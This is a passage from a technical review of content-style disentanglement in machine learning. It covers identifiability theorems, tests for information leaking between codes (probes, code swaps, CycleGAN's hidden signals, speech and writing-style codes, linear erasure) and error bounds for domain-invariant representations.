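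Kong and colleagues' practical goal was to classify images in an unlabelled target domain. They treat each domain's style variables as increasing functions of shared underlying variables, much as the same brightness percentile can correspond to different brightness levels in two image collections. Their classifier uses both content and these shared style variables, because style may also help predict the label.

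On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the method averaged 93.5% accuracy on the target domain, compared with 91.3% for the best earlier method. Most of the improvement over plain classification came from adding a loss that rewards confident predictions on the target images, which raised accuracy from 82.1% to 92.0%. The content-style model added the last 1.5 points. On Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, it added only 0.4 points. The model had four style variables, which would require nine domains, but PACS has four.

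Labels can also help to identify content. *Latent Covariate Shift* (2022) assumes that only content influences the label. After its method recovers a set of variables, it can use labels from the source domains to find out which of them are content.

### Latent distribution matching

Shrestha and Fu call their approach latent distribution matching. They look for an encoder that loses no information and meets two conditions:

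- The content codes have the same distribution in every domain.
- Within each domain, the content code is independent of the style code.

Under domain variability, the first condition makes the content code depend only on content, and the second then keeps content out of the style code. Their theorem doesn't require the variables within a block to be independent, and it can apply with only two domains. But the rotated code also meets both conditions, so they are not enough without an assumption that excludes it.

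Shrestha and Fu also proved a version for the usual case where the numbers of content and style variables are unknown. The codes then have more entries than there are variables, so a model could encode the whole image in the style code and leave the content code constant, because a constant has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of everything. To prevent this, the method chooses the solution with the fewest nonzero style entries. For example, with two content variables and one style variable, encoding everything as style takes three nonzero style entries instead of one.

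In practice, they train a generative adversarial network that turns one set of random numbers into a content code and another into a style code for a given domain. A generator combines the two codes into an image, and a discriminator for each domain compares these images with real ones. The content and style codes are independent because the random numbers that produce them are independent. A penalty on the size of the style entries approximates the number of nonzero entries.

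They tested this on AFHQ, a collection of animal faces divided into cats, dogs and wild animals, and on two collections of celebrity portraits. On animal faces, the content was mainly the pose and the style was the kind of animal. The images were about as realistic as those from the 2023 method of Xie and others, but the styles were much more varied. The average perceptual distance between images with the same content and different styles was 0.50 on animal faces, compared with 0.16 for the earlier method, and 0.36 compared with 0.07 on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution portraits divided into men and women. Without the sparsity penalty, changing the content code hardly changed the pose, which is consistent with the style code holding nearly all the information.

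To translate an image, the method searches for the codes that best reproduce it and combines the content code with a style from the target domain. Shrestha and Fu measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the distributions of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. On animal faces, their method scored 13.7 and StarGAN v2, a system built for translation, scored 16.8. On CelebA-HQ, their method scored 16.6, which was worse than StarGAN v2's 13.7.

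Neither FID nor the variety score would detect the error in the slant example. If a model reversed the pose of every animal it translated, the results could have the right distribution and as much variety as before. The evidence that translation kept the content comes from looking at sample images, in which the pose mostly stayed the same.

### Orthogonal directions of change

Timilsina and colleagues replace statistical independence with what they call content-style differential independence. The condition concerns the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives, which has one column per latent variable. Each column gives the change in every pixel when that variable increases slightly. With J_c for the content columns and J_s for the style columns, the condition is

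J_cᵀ J_s = 0

so every content direction is orthogonal to every style direction.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels with the values c + s and c − s. Raising c moves the image along (1, 1), and raising s moves it along (1, −1). The dot product of these two directions is zero, so the condition holds. It would still hold if s tended to be high whenever c was high, because it depends only on how each variable changes the image. Both variables affect both pixels, so this image would not satisfy the sparsity condition of Yan and others.

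The condition about directions is needed for only half of the theorem. According to the theorem, matching the distribution of images in every domain is enough to recover content, given domain variability. Recovering style also requires orthogonality, both in the true generator and in the learned one, and every style variable must affect the image in its own way. The proof for style has three steps:

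1. The learned content code does not depend on style, so a change in style can reach the learned generator only through the style code. The true and learned style directions therefore span the same space.
2. A change in content could affect the learned generator through both codes. But the true change is orthogonal to the style space, and so is the part that passes through the learned content code. The part that passes through the style code must then be zero.
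3. Every change in the style code alters the image, so the style code cannot have changed at all.

If the true directions are not quite orthogonal, some content gets into the style code. Suppose content moves a two-pixel image along (1, 0), and style moves it along (0.5, 0.87), which is 60 degrees away. The learned generator still has to use orthogonal directions. It keeps the style direction and divides the content change into two parts:

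(1, 0) = 0.5 × (0.5, 0.87) + (0.75, −0.43)

The first part lies along the style direction, so it goes into the style code, which becomes s + 0.5c. The second part is orthogonal to the style direction and can belong to the content code, which is still c. If the true directions were 84 degrees apart, the style code would be s + 0.10c.

Timilsina and colleagues prove a general limit. If the angle between the directions is at least 90° − ξ, then

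‖∂ŝ/∂c‖ ≤ (sin ξ / σ) ‖J_c‖

The left side measures how strongly the style code ŝ responds to content. On the right, σ is the smallest effect that a one-unit change in the style code can have on the image, and ‖J_c‖ is the largest effect that a one-unit change in the true content can have. In the example, both are 1 and ξ is 30 degrees, so the limit is 0.5, which equals the amount of content in the style code. The limit is weak if some changes in the style code barely alter the image.

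Content remains recoverable in this theorem because the part about content relies on domain variability, with the problems described above, and not on orthogonality. Orthogonality probably helps with content more than the theorem suggests, since it rules out the rotated code. Changing the brightness under that code would also rotate the content, moving the image partly in a content direction. But orthogonality does not rule out the reversed slant, because replacing c with 1 − c only flips the sign of the content direction.

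### Testing orthogonality

Timilsina and colleagues estimate J_cᵀJ_s from a few random combinations of pixels, eight per image in the digit experiment, because computing the whole Jacobian for every image would be too slow. They divide the result by the sizes of the two Jacobians, so the model cannot lower the penalty just by shrinking them, as it could with the difference loss in Domain Separation Networks.

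Their test on digits had one domain with coloured digits and another with coloured backgrounds. For each digit, three of the ten colours were rare, making up about 7% of its images in total, compared with 30% if colour had been independent of the digit. A linear model then predicted the true digit from the content code and the true colour from the style code.

| Method | R² for content | R² for style |
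|---|---|---|
| Independent blocks (Shrestha and Fu) | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Dependent codes, no orthogonality penalty | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Dependent codes with the penalty | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The penalty improved style far more than content, as the theorem predicts. The content score is well below 1, partly because a linear model cannot undo every invertible function that the theorem allows. The table does not show how much colour remained in the content code or how much of the digit was in the style code.

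On real images, the method had the best FID for translation on both datasets. The variety score is the perceptual distance again.

| Method | Animal faces: FID | Variety | CelebA-HQ: FID | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN v2 | 15.0 | 0.36 | 14.3 | 0.31 |
| Xie and others (2023) | 17.6 | 0.37 | 19.7 | 0.20 |
| Shrestha and Fu | 10.5 | 0.41 | 24.6 | 0.28 |
| Timilsina and colleagues | 7.1 | 0.44 | 12.9 | 0.31 |

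These scores are not directly comparable with those in the earlier paper, where the method of Shrestha and Fu scored 13.7 on animal faces and 16.6 on CelebA-HQ. Neither set of scores measures whether content was altered. The sample images are more informative on this point. When the pose changed but the style code stayed fixed, the model without the penalty generated a tiger and then a leopard, while the full model kept generating the same animal. The method of Xie and others sometimes generated dogs with the ears of the source cats.

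The penalty also needs a suitable weight. On digits, FID was 27.4 without the penalty, about 24 at weights of 0.01 and 1, and 31.5 at a weight of 10. Timilsina and colleagues suggest choosing the weight by FID, which requires no content or style labels, but FID would not reveal a reversed pose.

### A little extra information

A little extra information can rule out the reversed slant. One option is to match the distributions of corresponding subgroups as well as whole domains. Suppose a label marks the images with c below 0.3 in both domains. The reversed code would give these images values below 0.3 in the first domain and above 0.7 in the second, so their distributions would not match. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* cites a proof that two pairs of subgroups can be enough, if they differ suitably. But this method requires a subgroup label for every image.

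Shrestha and colleagues show that a single matched pair can be enough under different conditions. In the slant example, c and 1 − c are equal only when c is one half, so a randomly chosen pair would almost certainly reveal the reversal. To rule out more complicated mixtures, their theorem also requires each source feature to affect the target in a sufficiently sparse pattern. They report that up to ten pairs usually give sensible results for images of 128 by 128 pixels.

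Their setting is simpler than the usual model of content and style because every source image has exactly one correct translation, whereas the outline drawings of shoes that MUNIT translates can each have more than one.

### Premises the theorems share

The theorems for unpaired domains assume an invertible generator. This assumption fails when a digit has the same colour as its background, because the image then contains no trace of the digit. The methods of Shrestha and Fu and of Timilsina and colleagues also use one generator for all domains, so they suit images of the same format better than mixed data such as text and sound. Their latent variables are continuous, but digit identity is discrete, so the theory does not fully cover even the digit experiment.

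The theorems also assume exact knowledge of each domain's distribution, which would take infinite data, while AFHQ has about 5,000 training images per domain. Training must also match these distributions perfectly, but adversarial training is often unstable and can leave out part of the real distribution. The bound that Timilsina and colleagues prove for inexact orthogonality still assumes a perfect match, so it does not show that a nearly perfect match gives nearly correct codes.

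Content must also have the same distribution in every domain. If facial expression is content and the women in a collection of portraits smile more often than the men, a translator between the two groups that matches their distributions exactly has to change some expressions.

None of these theorems covers domains absent from training. Kong and colleagues obtain a guarantee for an unlabelled target domain, but only because its images are used in training. The theorems don't constrain how an encoder trained only on green and orange digits represents a purple one.

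## How can one tell whether one code leaks into the other?

The theorems about views and domains cannot guarantee that a trained model has separated content from style, so one has to test its codes. The three main tests are to predict style from the content code, to combine the codes of two inputs and inspect the output, and to measure how strongly the two codes depend on each other. Any of these tests can miss a leak, and the first and third can also fail a model that separates content from style perfectly.

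### Probing a code

A probe is a predictor trained on a frozen code. To check a content code for colour, one encodes a set of images, trains a small network to predict their colours from the codes, and scores it on other images. A low score may only mean that the probe was too simple, since a linear probe misses information stored nonlinearly.

A high score can also mislead, as in the earlier example of a style that equals content plus independent noise. If the content c and the noise n each have variance 1, the style s = c + n has variance 2. Predicting s from c leaves only the noise as the error, so a perfect content code predicts style with

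R² = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5

although nothing has leaked.

If the variables are Gaussian, other codes show how little the probe's score reveals:

| Content code | R² for style | Error in predicting style if c is also known |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.50 | Variance 1, the same as without the code |
| c + 0.5n | 0.90 | None |
| c + 0.01n | 0.51 | None |
| c − n | 0.00 | None |

The code c − n passes the style probe best but is a bad content code. It is independent of the style, c + n, so no probe can do better than guess. But anyone who knows the content can subtract it from the code to recover the noise, and then compute the style exactly. The code also explains only half the variance in content (R² = 0.5). Training an encoder only to defeat a style probe would favour this code over the perfect one.

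### What the code adds to the true content

A better question is how much the code helps to predict style once the true content is known. In terms of entropy H, which measures uncertainty, the answer is the conditional mutual information

I(ĉ; s | c) = H(s | c) − H(s | c, ĉ)

If the code ĉ is a function of content alone, adding it to c gives no further information, so the difference is zero. The difference is above zero for the other three codes in the table. The corresponding quantity for content in the style code ŝ is I(ŝ; c | s).

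This measure needs the true content. If the learned code were used instead, the result would always be zero, because a code adds no information to itself. An incomplete content label has the opposite effect and makes leakage look too high. Suppose slant is part of the content, and green digits tend to slant more. If the only label is the digit's class, a perfect content code will seem to leak colour, because the code includes slant and the label does not.

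The true content is known for artificial data. With real data, one can sometimes hold the content fixed, for example by recording many people reading the same sentence. One can also balance the test data so that content and style are independent. Anything a probe then recovers from one code about the other factor is leakage, although the probe may miss some.

The code c + 0.01n shows how sensitive the conditional measure is. The trace of style is a hundredth the size of the content, and a little rounding might destroy it, but a network trained to use the trace could amplify it.

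### Fresh probes after adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used tweets to test whether style has gone from the code when adversarial training ends with the adversarial classifier reduced to guessing. Their encoder learned to predict either whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, or whether it had mentioned another user. Through gradient reversal, it also learned to hide the author's race, gender or age from that classifier. The race labels were estimated from the author's location and words, so they partly reflect dialect.

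There were about 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing, balanced so that guessing would give 50% and the main task's label gave no clue to the author's group. On emoji sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same data. It scored 56.0%. The other pairs gave similar results:

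| Main task | Attribute | Network trained directly on the text | Probe, no adversary | Fresh probe after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but much less than one would infer from the adversary's score. A likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains, so it only has to make that one network fail, whereas a new probe is trained on a fixed code.

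Using five adversaries at once helped only a little, reducing the fresh probe's accuracy on sentiment and race from 56.0% to 54.8%. Raising the adversary's weight to 5 reduced the sentiment classifier's accuracy to chance.

Elazar and Goldberg also trained encoders on unbalanced data, for example with men writing 80% of the positive tweets and women 80% of the negative ones. On such data, a probe could predict gender with 80% accuracy from a code that contained only sentiment. They therefore balanced the probe's data so that sentiment alone would not help it predict gender.

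Even so, their probes may have overstated the leakage. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up co-written by Elazar, applied the gender and age probes to other collections of text and found that the probes had mostly learned patterns specific to one sample of tweets. After adversarial training, accuracy on the other collections was between 48% and 53%, except for age on blogs, where it was 55.1%. Even without an adversary, the age probe's accuracy fell from 67.9% on the original collection to about 50% or 51% on the others.

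Barrett and colleagues' result shows that a probe needs testing on a new sample, preferably from another source. It doesn't show that the codes were free of leaked information, since a probe trained on the new collections might have found other traces. They also did not retest race, which had the strongest signal.

### Swapping codes

A swap test combines the content code of one input with the style code of another and checks the output. If the content of a green 7 and the style of an orange 3 produce an orange 7, the swap has worked. This tests whether each code controls the part of the output it should, which is often what the user wants to know.

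But a swap can succeed even if the content code contains style. Suppose the content code contains the colour green as well as the digit. A decoder that also receives a style code can take the colour from the style code instead, and the output will look correct. A classifier trained on the content code alone might still rely on the green.

The test's result also depends on the judge. A person or a classifier examining the orange 7 may miss changes in slant, and neither will detect information hidden in very small changes to the pixels.

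### Hidden signals in CycleGAN

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017), the hidden information turned up in an image translator, CycleGAN. One of its networks, F, turns an aerial photograph into a street map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. Discriminators push the outputs to look real. A further loss requires each image to survive the round trip:

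‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

This is meant to make the map show what is in the photograph. But a map omits the colour of roofs and the position of most trees. Many photographs therefore fit the same map, and a map with no hidden information does not contain enough detail to reconstruct the original.

Chu and colleagues trained the model on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. Given a photograph it had not seen in training, the model reconstructed a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that area as plain grey. When the researchers amplified the map's contrast, faint variations appeared in the apparently empty parts.

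They then added random noise to the maps. Noise with a standard deviation of 3/256 of the brightness range, too weak to see, changed the reconstruction about as much as any noise could. Ordinary JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction, but smoother noise, which varied slowly across the map, had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a weak, fine-grained pattern and not in the visible map.

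In another test, they edited a tree into a photograph of a field, then repeated the edit with a tree in a different place, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the photograph generated from it contained both trees.

The training had met its objective, and the maps looked right. MUNIT's losses for recovering codes from a translated image could in principle also let a model hide information in the image, although MUNIT does not require the translation to preserve the original style. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel for the missing information, which would act much like a style code. A quick way to test a model is to add slight noise to its output or compress it. If the reconstruction then fails while the picture looks unchanged, the picture contained a hidden signal.

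### Speaker identity in speech codes

In *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis*, Torres, Roebel and Obin (2026) trained a generator to produce speech from a content code alone, to find out what the code contains. They left out the usual speaker input, so any resemblance to the original voice beyond chance had to come through the content code.

They measured resemblance with a speaker-verification system, which decides whether two recordings are of the same person. Its equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects at the same rate. This was 0.5% on real recordings, and guessing would give 50%. They also tested whether a probe could identify the speaker's gender from the generated speech. Always choosing the more common gender would be correct 52.9% of the time.

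| Content code | Bits per second | Verification error | Gender identified | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, learned from unlabelled speech | 1.2 million | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| ContentVec, trained to drop the speaker | 1.2 million | 16.3% | 91.0% | 0.6% |
| HuBERT, grouped into 256 clusters | 400 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 2.3% |
| 256 symbols, trained to reconstruct HuBERT | 400 | 15.7% | 99.2% | 1.1% |
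| 256 symbols, trained to predict text | 400 | 46.6% | 53.0% | 2.7% |

Narrowing the code did not by itself remove the speaker's voice. At the same 400 bits per second, the code trained for reconstruction kept much of the voice, while the one trained to predict text lost nearly all of it. In AutoVC, by contrast, the decoder receives the voice separately, so the encoder can leave it out. Training on text was also insufficient by itself, since without the restriction to a fixed set of symbols, speakers could still be verified from the text-trained code with an error of only 8.6%.

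These figures are a lower bound on the leakage, because the generator may not use everything in the code. A generator with three times as many parameters gave almost the same results, with an error of 47.7% for the text-trained code, which makes a large amount of undetected leakage less likely but still possible.

*Content is What Remains*, by Wagner, Thallinger and colleagues (2026), comes closer to the conditional measure. If z is the sequence of symbols representing a recording, its entropy given the true words c, H(z | c), limits how much z can reveal about any kind of style once the words are known. If every reading of a sentence gives the same symbols, this entropy is zero and no style can leak. One can test this without listing the possible styles, but one needs recordings of different people saying the same words.

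Wagner and colleagues fine-tuned HuBERT on such recordings so that matching sentences would get matching codes. A probe identified the speaker 93.1% of the time from the original HuBERT codes and 1.2% of the time from the fine-tuned ones. The proportion of symbols that differed between two readings of the same sentence fell from about 23% to 7%. The codes still contained some information about emotion, since a probe identified the emotion 32.1% of the time, down from 55.4%. The recordings for that test used the same two sentences throughout, so the words are unlikely to explain the result.

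Where speaker information remains depends on the system. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, found it spread across many parts of the speech signal, and the amount that reached the symbols varied with the method and the network layer. *SDP-Codec* (2026) probed MSRCodec, which divides speech into several streams, and found substantial speaker information in the streams for prosody and residual detail. Testing only the stream labelled as content would have missed this.

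### Subjects copied from a style picture

Diffusion models can take style from a reference picture and content from a text prompt. If the reference is a painting of a car and the prompt describes a castle, a car in the output shows that content has leaked through the style input.

In *SafeStyle*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on 24 reference pictures, each combined with ten prompts about unrelated subjects. They counted a generated image as showing leakage if CLIP, a network that compares images with text, matched it more closely to the reference's subject than to the prompt's.

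| Method | Images leaked | Style similarity |
|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | 100% | 0.518 |
| InstantStyle | 36.4% | 0.361 |
| StyleAligned | 25.8% | 0.399 |
| SafeStyle | 0.8% | 0.474 |
| Six other methods | 0 to 1.2% | 0.276 to 0.384 |

IP-Adapter had the highest style similarity because it copied the reference. A style score on its own therefore rewards leakage. Leakage is also hard to detect when the prompt asks for an object that is already in the reference, such as a car.

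The test counts only cases where the wrong subject dominates. A castle with the outline of a car could pass, as could an image that copied the style picture's layout. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a measure for such cases that uses image features to check whether the output has moved away from the content picture and towards the structure of the style picture.

Removing everything associated with content also removes some of the style. When Yang and colleagues deleted all the directions in the reference's code that varied with its subject, leakage fell from 27.9% to 0.8%, but style similarity also fell, from 0.485 to 0.445, because some of those directions also carried brushwork and shape. Their full method keeps the directions that content and style share and limits how strongly the reference can affect the image. This gave the same leakage but a higher similarity of 0.474. *CLeaR* (2026) describes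 this trade-off at every stage of style transfer.

### Topic in writing-style codes

Style codes for text often contain the topic, because writers tend to return to the same subjects. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, controlled this overlap with English translations of the Bible. The translation is the style and the passage is the content. They defined the overlap as

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

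where C is the passage and S is the translation. At α = 0, each translation in the training data covers different passages, so the passage alone reveals the translation. At α = 1, all the translations cover the same passages, and the passage reveals nothing.

A classifier trained to tell two translations apart, using no shared passages, scored 94.9% on similar test data but 55.3%, close to guessing, on test data with fully shared passages. It had therefore mostly learned which passages belonged to which translation. A classifier trained on shared passages scored between 85.9% and 88.6% at every level of overlap.

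Liu and colleagues then used a probe on each classifier's internal codes to match passages to their counterparts in another translation. The probe succeeded more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained without shared passages and less than 10% for those trained on fully shared ones. The test translations covered the same passages, so true dependence between content and style cannot explain the matches.

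Most collections of writing have no parallel versions, but one can still estimate how well a classifier would do using content alone. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), a classifier that identifies authors from research abstracts had a ceiling of 53.2%. It scored 31.0% on abstracts that a language model had written in a neutral style from the same outlines, so only the part of an imitation system's score above 31.0% should count as successful imitation.

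*STEB*, a benchmark by Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), compares 40 text-encoding models, many of them built to capture style. In one task, a model has to match texts by style, with another text on the same topic as a decoy. Guessing would score 50% in versions with two candidates and less in those with more. The best model scored 46%. LUAR, which learns from posts by the same authors, scored about 11%, which suggests that it usually chose the decoy.

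Topic information that leaks into a style code helps identify authors who keep to their usual subjects, but not those who change subject. At finding other texts by the same author, a version of LUAR, which retains topic information, scored 77.6, compared with 49.6 for StyleDistance, a model trained to ignore topic. When Rivera Soto and colleagues tested authorship on pairs without topic clues, StyleDistance did slightly better, at 62.2 to 61.2.

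### Measuring dependence between the codes

One can also measure, without labels, how much the content code and the style code depend on each other. The result is hard to interpret, because even perfect codes depend on each other when content and style do. In the example with s = c + n, the correct codes have a correlation of 0.71, so a model with uncorrelated codes would be wrong. A constant content code would also show zero dependence, although it carries no information about content.

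The estimate itself can miss dependence. Correlation misses nonlinear relations, as with the difference loss in Domain Separation Networks. Checking entries one at a time misses information spread over several of them. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, give the example of a factor that is 1 when exactly one of two code entries is 1:

| First entry | Second entry | Style |
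|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all four rows are equally common, neither entry alone gives any information about the style, but the two together determine it. Most standard disentanglement metrics compare single entries with single factors, so they miss this dependence.

Mahon and colleagues found a second flaw, in how metrics match entries to factors. Suppose the first entry is always 0 for blue squares, always 1 for yellow circles, and random for yellow squares and blue circles. It predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy. If the second entry is pure noise, many metrics will assign the first entry to both factors. If the second entry instead predicts shape with 70% accuracy, the code is closer to having a separate entry for each factor, yet three common metrics give it a lower score. Errors like these may partly explain why the metrics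 disagreed in the study by Locatello and colleagues.

Mahon and colleagues instead match all the factors to entries of the code at once, using a different entry for each factor. They then remove a factor's entry, train a network to predict the factor from the remaining entries, and compare its accuracy with that obtained from the full code. If accuracy hardly drops, the factor was also stored in the other entries. Without this comparison, a code with no information at all would pass the test. For a code split into style and content blocks, the same test would compare how well the style code alone predicts content with how well both codes together predict it. This still doesn't separate leakage from a true dependence between style and content, so the test data need to be balanced.

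### Linear erasure

Linear erasure comes with a guarantee that adversarial training lacks. The best linear prediction of style from a code h uses the weights

w = Cov(h, h)⁻¹ Cov(h, s)

If every entry of the code has zero covariance with the style, all the weights are zero, and the best linear prediction is the average style. Erasure makes these covariances zero by applying a linear map to the code. LEACE, an erasure method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, computes this map from a formula instead of training an adversary. After erasure, no linear probe can beat a constant guess, however long it trains. This holds for the data used to compute the covariances, but may not hold for new data.

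A nonlinear probe may still succeed after erasure. In the earlier example where the style code is the square of the content code, the covariance is already zero, so erasure would change nothing.

Erasure can also remove too much. In the example with s = c + n, no style has leaked into the perfect content code, but the code's covariance with style is 1. Because the code has only one entry, a linear method can reduce the covariance to zero only by deleting that entry, which removes all the content.

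In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) aim to avoid this second problem. Their data pair each image with an expert's description, and they ask what the image adds to the description. Separate networks encode the image and the description. Their method finds the directions in the two codes that correlate most strongly and removes a direction from the image code only if its correlation is above a threshold, usually 0.4. What remains resembles a private code for the image, although by design it may keep a little shared information.

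To measure what remained, they made artificial images from known factors. The description contained one factor, A, almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.95, and two others only weakly, with correlations of 0.3. The goal was to remove A and keep the weak ones. Linear and quadratic probes then tried to recover each factor from the remaining code:

| Factor | Probe | R² from the remaining code |
|---|---|---|
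| A | Linear | 0.05 |
| First weak factor | Linear | 0.71 |
| Second weak factor | Linear | 0.64 |
| A | Quadratic | 0.82 |

The method left most of the information about A in the code, although it passed the linear probe test. A quadratic probe recovered A about as well as a linear probe recovered it from an ordinary image code (0.83). VCCA-private, a model with explicit shared and private codes, did worse on the linear test, with an average R² of 0.84 for A in the code it kept. In a simpler calculation with similar factors, exact erasure removed A but also deleted both weak factors entirely, although the description captured only 9% of their variance.

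Tello Ayala and colleagues also tested skin images that dermatologists had annotated with 48 features. They gave the description network 45 of these and withheld three, including crust. Adding the remaining image code improved predictions of malignancy, lowering the log loss by 0.073 in one run and 0.051 in another. Supplying the crust annotations reduced this benefit by 0.020 and 0.009 more than supplying shuffled ones, though the second figure could be due to chance. Crust therefore seems to explain a small part of what the image code added. When retraining included the crust annotations, linear probes found less information about crust in the remaining code, but nonlinear probes could still recover it. On a separate collection of skin images, adding the remaining code made the predictions worse.

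## When does removing domain information raise the error?

Removing all domain information from the content code can raise a classifier's error on a new domain, even though leakage tests count any such information as a fault. The error must rise at least somewhat when class proportions differ between the domains and the classes could otherwise be told apart perfectly. It can also rise when the proportions are the same, if the encoder matches inputs from one class in one domain with inputs from a different class in the other.

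### Why researchers expected invariant codes to transfer

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the setting of Domain Separation Networks, a model has labels for the source domain but not for the target. The case for invariant codes rests largely on a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2007. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, write it as

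ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d + λ

The left side is the error rate of a classifier h on the target. The terms on the right are:

- ε_S(h), its error rate on the source, which the labelled data measure.
- d, the difference between the domains. Any two classifiers that the model could learn disagree on some share of the source and some share of the target, and d is the largest possible gap between these shares. Estimating it takes no labels.
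- λ, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier the model could learn can achieve.

Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most d higher on the target than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

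Training can reduce the first two terms by classifying the source well and by aligning the domains, for example with gradient reversal. But λ can't be measured without target labels, and it can't be assumed to stay small because it depends on the encoder. Once the encoder is fixed, λ is minimised only over classifiers that use its output. Johansson and colleagues show that fixing the encoder can never raise d or lower λ, so the sum of the first two terms can fall while λ rises.

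### A perfect alignment that swaps the classes

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes et al., 2019) gives an example in which removing domain information raises the error as much as possible. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2. An input is positive if it lies between −1/2 and 3/2, and negative otherwise. This rule classifies both domains perfectly, so λ is 0.

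Now let the encoder add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of codes are uniform between 0 and 1, so d is 0 as well.

| Input | Domain | Code | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | Source | 0.25 | Negative |
| 1.25 | Target | 0.25 | Positive |
| −0.25 | Source | 0.75 | Positive |
| 1.75 | Target | 0.75 | Negative |

The two domains have opposite labels at every code value, so any prediction is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Every classifier's error rates on the two domains therefore sum to 1, which means the alignment has raised λ from 0 to 1. A classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target input wrong.

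An encoder that mapped each target input x to 2 − x instead would have worked. The codes would again be uniform, but the positive ones would lie above 1/2 in both domains. Both encoders allow zero source error and perfect alignment, so only target labels could show which one is right. This is the same ambiguity as the reversed slant in unpaired domains.

Zhao and colleagues also proved an upper bound that replaces λ with the distance between the correct labelling rules of the two domains. This distance is easier to interpret than λ, but neither can be observed during training.

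### What label shift forces

In that example the classes were equally common in both domains, so a good invariant code existed. When the class proportions differ between domains (label shift), an exactly invariant code causes errors no matter which encoder produces it.

Suppose half the source and 90% of the target is positive. If the codes have the same distribution in both domains, a classifier that uses only the code must predict "positive" at the same rate, p, in both. Its error rate in each domain is at least the difference between p and the true share of positives, so

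ε_S + ε_T ≥ |p − 0.5| + |0.9 − p| ≥ 0.4

A classifier that is perfect on the source has p = 0.5 and gets at least 40% of the target wrong. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the general result for fairness, with groups of people in place of domains, in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. The floor is the difference between the two domains' shares of positives. If the codes are only roughly invariant, the floor drops by their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two domains in the probability of any set of codes. A distance of 0.1 would lower the floor here to 0.3.

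A perfect code must therefore contain some information about the domain. Even if the code contains only the correct class, a domain classifier could guess "target" for every positive and "source" for every negative. It would be right for 90% of target examples and 50% of source examples, or 70% overall if the domains are the same size. Adversarial training that pushes this accuracy down to 50% removes information about the class.

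Zhao and colleagues published a different bound:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(codes))²

Each d_JS is the square root of a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average. The bound applies when the labels differ between domains at least as much as the codes do. For exactly invariant codes, the second distance is zero and the floor is half the divergence between the labels. In the example the average share of positives is 0.7. With H for entropy and base-2 logarithms, the divergence is

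H(0.7) − ½ (H(0.5) + H(0.9)) = 0.881 − 0.734 = 0.147

The floor is then about 0.07 instead of 0.4, because the proof loses precision in two places. It replaces the total variation distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is never larger and is much smaller here (0.147 against 0.4). It also works with the square roots of the two error rates, and converting these back into a plain sum can lower the floor by up to a factor of two. For exactly invariant codes, this floor is at most half of the simpler one.

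Both lower bounds apply only to the sum of the errors. They don't show that a model without alignment would do better, since its target error might be even larger. In the swapped-class case, both bounds are 0 although the actual sum is 1.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhao and colleagues used gradient reversal to train networks to transfer between three digit datasets, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, in which some digits are more common than others. In four transfers, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The fall was more pronounced when they made the source less balanced, for example by removing 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST. This fits the theory, but accuracy curves alone cannot show whether label shift forced the errors or whether they came from swapped classes or ordinary overfitting to the source.

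Zhao and Gordon used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000, with gender as the domain. The share of high earners was 31.0% among men and 11.3% among women, so the floor for exactly invariant codes is 0.197.

| Weight of the adversary | Sum of the two error rates | Difference in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
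| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

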